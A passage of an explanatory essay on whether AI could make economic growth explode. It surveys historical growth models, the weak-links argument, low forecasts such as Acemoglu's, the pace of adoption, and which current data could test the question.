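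If Hanson is right, growth has already jumped at least twice, so another jump would not in itself be new, but it would be faster than the earlier ones. The change to farming took a few thousand years and the change to industry a few hundred. He calculates that if the next one followed the pattern of the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear signs, and might grow a millionfold in the two years after that.

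Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explained the acceleration without separate growth modes. Inventing something takes the same resources however many people use it. If everyone is equally likely to invent something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions. For most of history, better technology mainly allowed more people to survive, and those people invented more in turn. The population's percentage growth rate should therefore be proportional to its size, which makes growth faster than exponential. Kremer also found that among societies isolated from one another, those with larger initial populations had faster technological change.

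Over the long run, the world's population has grown faster as it has become larger, but this pattern does not hold in every period. In Kremer's data, the population was about 18 times as large in 1960 as in the year 1, and its growth rate had risen from about 0.06% a year to 2%. But between 5000 BC and the year 1, the population grew 34-fold while its growth rate less than doubled. The growth rate has fallen since the 1960s, because people tend to have fewer children as they become richer. AI might restore the link between output and invention, since companies can spend extra income on more AI systems that do research.

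Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, used world output since 10,000 BC to fit a growth model with random shocks. In his preferred estimate, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. The model projects that output will become infinite, with a median date of 2047. Roodman does not take this literally, but concludes that output could grow enormously or collapse, and that the world economy may be less stable than the past two centuries suggest.

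Those two centuries are the main difficulty for his model, because US output per person has grown by a fairly steady 1.7% a year since 1820. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, even find that productivity rises by a constant amount instead of a constant percentage. A productivity index that gains one point a year grows by 1% when it stands at 100 but by only 0.5% at 200. The case for acceleration therefore depends heavily on the worse data, since the better data show none.

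### How bad the early data are

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, accepts that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution but finds almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who commented on the essay, noted that an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population for the year 1 would matter a great deal. On Kremer's figures, the population doubled about every 1,850 years between 10,000 BC and the year 1, and about every 1,100 years from then until 1500. If the population in the year 1 were 1.5 times Kremer's figure, the doubling times would be about 1,700 and 2,000 years, which means growth would have slowed rather than accelerated.

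Christiano still favoured continuous acceleration, partly because it is a simpler hypothesis than three separate modes. In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman found it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes and that all the episodes have already happened. He added that believing in episodes does not make an explosion less likely, since Hanson believes in them and expects the next one to be enormous. The historical record is good evidence that growth rates can change by a large factor, so it gives us little reason to treat 3% growth as a ceiling, but it is very weak evidence that the next change will come this century.

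### Weak links

Economists who doubt that AI will cause such a jump often point to the tasks it cannot do. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) starts from the economist William Baumol's observation, known as the cost disease. Industries whose productivity rises quickly, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while those that improve slowly, such as many services, grow. Economic growth then depends more on essential work that is hard to improve than on what we do well.

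Suppose making a product takes ten one-hour tasks. Once a machine can do a task, it finishes it in a hundredth of an hour, and an hour of machine time costs the same as an hour of a worker's time.

| Tasks the machine does | Hours per product | Output from the same total hours | Share of costs that goes to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 times | 100% |
| Five | 5.05 | 2 times | 99% |
| Nine | 1.09 | 9 times | 92% |
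| All ten | 0.1 | 100 times | 0% |

Most of the gain comes from automating the last task. Until then, a faster machine makes little difference. Another hundredfold increase in its speed would raise output by only 1% if it does five tasks, and by 9% if it does nine.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones, whose 1995 equation economists now apply to AI research, calls the tasks that people still have to do weak links. He points out that our desktop computers have 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can solve a huge set of equations instantly, but a person still has to decide which equations are worth solving. Jones therefore expects large gains only once AI has taken over the vast majority of these tasks.

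Jones also thinks that weak links could make the dangers arrive sooner. A chain breaks if someone damages a single link, so an AI that was superhuman only at software engineering could help a criminal hack the financial system, even if it were nowhere near able to run a bank. If he is right, harm from AI could become unprecedented long before growth does.

The example assumes that every product needs all ten tasks. People sometimes avoid a weak link by changing the product, such as by streaming a film instead of going to a cinema with ushers and a projectionist. This is harder for surgery or childcare, so the argument is probably strongest for services that people value partly because other people provide them.

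### Why growth forecasts differ so much

In the best-known low forecast, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Daron Acemoglu (2024) estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Most rich countries gain more than that in a single good year. He got this figure by multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI would profitably take over during the decade, about 4.6%, by an average cost saving of a little over 14%.

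The method is sound for small changes, but the result depends on the two numbers. In *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?*, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) used the same method with other estimates from the literature and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's estimate. The cost savings he used came from studies of early AI tools, which helped people write or answer customers but could not carry out long tasks by themselves. His estimate now looks too low as a forecast of what AI would be able to do.

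Acemoglu's method would not produce an explosion even with much higher numbers. If AI took over half of all tasks and halved their cost, productivity would rise by 25% over ten years, or about 2.3% a year, which would roughly double American growth. Growth becomes explosive only if one assumes that better AI also speeds up research and pays for more AI, as Davidson and colleagues do in their model of the economic loop. Acemoglu leaves out this feedback, but their model omits the weak links, the tasks AI can't yet do that hold back output. The two forecasts therefore rest on different assumptions, and whether growth becomes explosive depends on whether AI can take over those last tasks before the feedback runs out.

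In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, William Nordhaus (2021) looked in economic statistics for signs that should precede an explosion in growth. If computers were replacing workers on a large scale, productivity growth should rise, the owners of capital should receive a growing share of income, and computers and software should make up more of the capital stock. Most of his tests came out negative. The few trends consistent with a singularity were so slow that he thought any singularity was many decades off.

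His data end before ChatGPT, and at least one of the trends has probably sped up since then because companies have bought so many AI chips. The result of the productivity test has apparently not changed much. Jones still describes American growth as stable at about 2% a year, as it has been for 150 years, although he thinks it distinctly possible that AI will speed it up.

The share of income that goes to capital may also give very little warning before machines can do every task. In the example with ten tasks, people still receive 92% of income when the machine does nine of them, and nothing once it does all ten.

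### Replacing labour in general

Machines have replaced people at particular tasks for centuries, and most workers have found other work. In the 1920s, machines took over much of car assembly. Saddle makers lost income, but machinists and car designers earned more because there were many more cars to design. A machine that could do every task as cheaply as a person would leave displaced workers with no other jobs to move into.

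In his IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson pictures all tasks as a landscape, with those that people do best on the highest ground. Water covers the tasks that machines do better, and it rises as machines improve. So far it has covered a little more land each year. But if much of human work lies on a wide plateau, machines could approach the human level for decades with modest effects, and then a small improvement would make them better than people at most of that work at once.

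Hanson argues that machines able to replace human labour would transform growth even if they were no cleverer than we are. About two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so replacing labour would affect most of the economy. Even a perfect manufacturing technology would mainly affect a sector that, when he wrote, produced less than a tenth of American output.

This is a good argument that human-level machines would matter more than any particular invention. The plateau is more doubtful. Hanson expected the first human-level machines to be computer copies of human brains, which would be about as good as people at most tasks. Language models are much more uneven. They have produced proofs that mathematicians struggle to follow, but Kirgis and colleagues found that they could not yet produce an acceptable research paper on an open-ended question. If later systems stay this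 uneven, they will be able to do some tasks long before others, and people will have more warning.

### Less time to adapt

Whether people have enough time to respond depends on how fast the technology changes and how fast institutions can act. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the American drug regulator, which must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead and held its meeting on the first COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban Missile Crisis negotiations, thought the United States would have chosen a much riskier course if it had had to decide within 24 hours.

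Ord adds that self-improvement could speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them. If each new model were a much bigger step than the last, society would also lose the chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems. People learned to make cars safer over decades of accidents, most of which did little harm compared with what cars could do.

People had a lot of time to adapt to earlier technologies. Paul David reports in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that in 1899, almost two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share took roughly another two decades to reach half. Computers were also slow to raise productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that he could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics,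 and American productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s.

AI has reached individuals far faster than electricity did. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users within a year of its launch in November 2022, and OpenAI reported 800 million in October 2025. The comparison is slightly unfair because ChatGPT's users already had phones and internet connections, whereas electricity companies had to put up the wires.

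Firms have been slower to adopt AI. The share of American firms reporting AI use on the same Census Bureau question rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. These figures come from *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. If the share kept rising at that rate, it would pass half in a little under five years. That would be much faster than factories switched to electric motors, but the figure for factories measures how much of the work electricity did, while a firm may count as an AI user if a few employees draft letters with it.

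McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, also from August, comes closer to measuring the effect. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40% were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on their earnings before interest and tax did not rise from 37%. Companies may be reporting costs before benefits, as they did with computers, or competition may be forcing them to pass the gains on to customers. The figures are also consistent with agents not yet being very useful, and with the finding that programmers who use AI write far more code but release only somewhat more software.

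Inventions now become widely available very quickly, but the time they then take to produce measurable results has not clearly changed so far. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adaptation is the slowest stage.

### What current data can test

Faster growth is the easiest of the four breaks to test. Growth in US output per person of 5% or more a year for a decade, with no slump to recover from, would be far outside the country's record since 1820. The same growth in a poorer country would be weaker evidence of a break, because Japan and others have grown that fast by adopting technology that richer countries already had. But normal growth would not rule out the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

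Researchers can also start to measure whether people have less time to adapt. AI seems to be improving faster than firms can make use of it, given METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast and McKinsey's flat figure for earnings. But the new abilities may be of little use to most firms. To tell which explanation is right, economists could compare companies founded since 2023, which have no old routines to change, with established ones in the same industry. If the new companies gained much more from AI, slow adaptation would be the more likely explanation.

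Current labour statistics can show that AI has not replaced human workers in general, but not how close it is to doing so. The most useful evidence may come from new kinds of work. In earlier waves of automation, people moved into jobs that had not existed before. If AI systems took over new jobs as quickly as employers created them, that would be a departure from that pattern, and it could appear in job advertisements years before it affected the total wage bill.

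Loss of control depends almost entirely on systems that do not yet exist. People have failed to control the effects of technology before. Buyers of steam engines did not intend to warm the climate, for example, but they could always switch the engines off. Developers can test whether they are able to stop and correct current AI systems, but not yet whether the same methods would work on a system far more capable than themselves. Growth statistics would not show whether humans had lost control, because an economy could keep doubling after they had stopped directing it.
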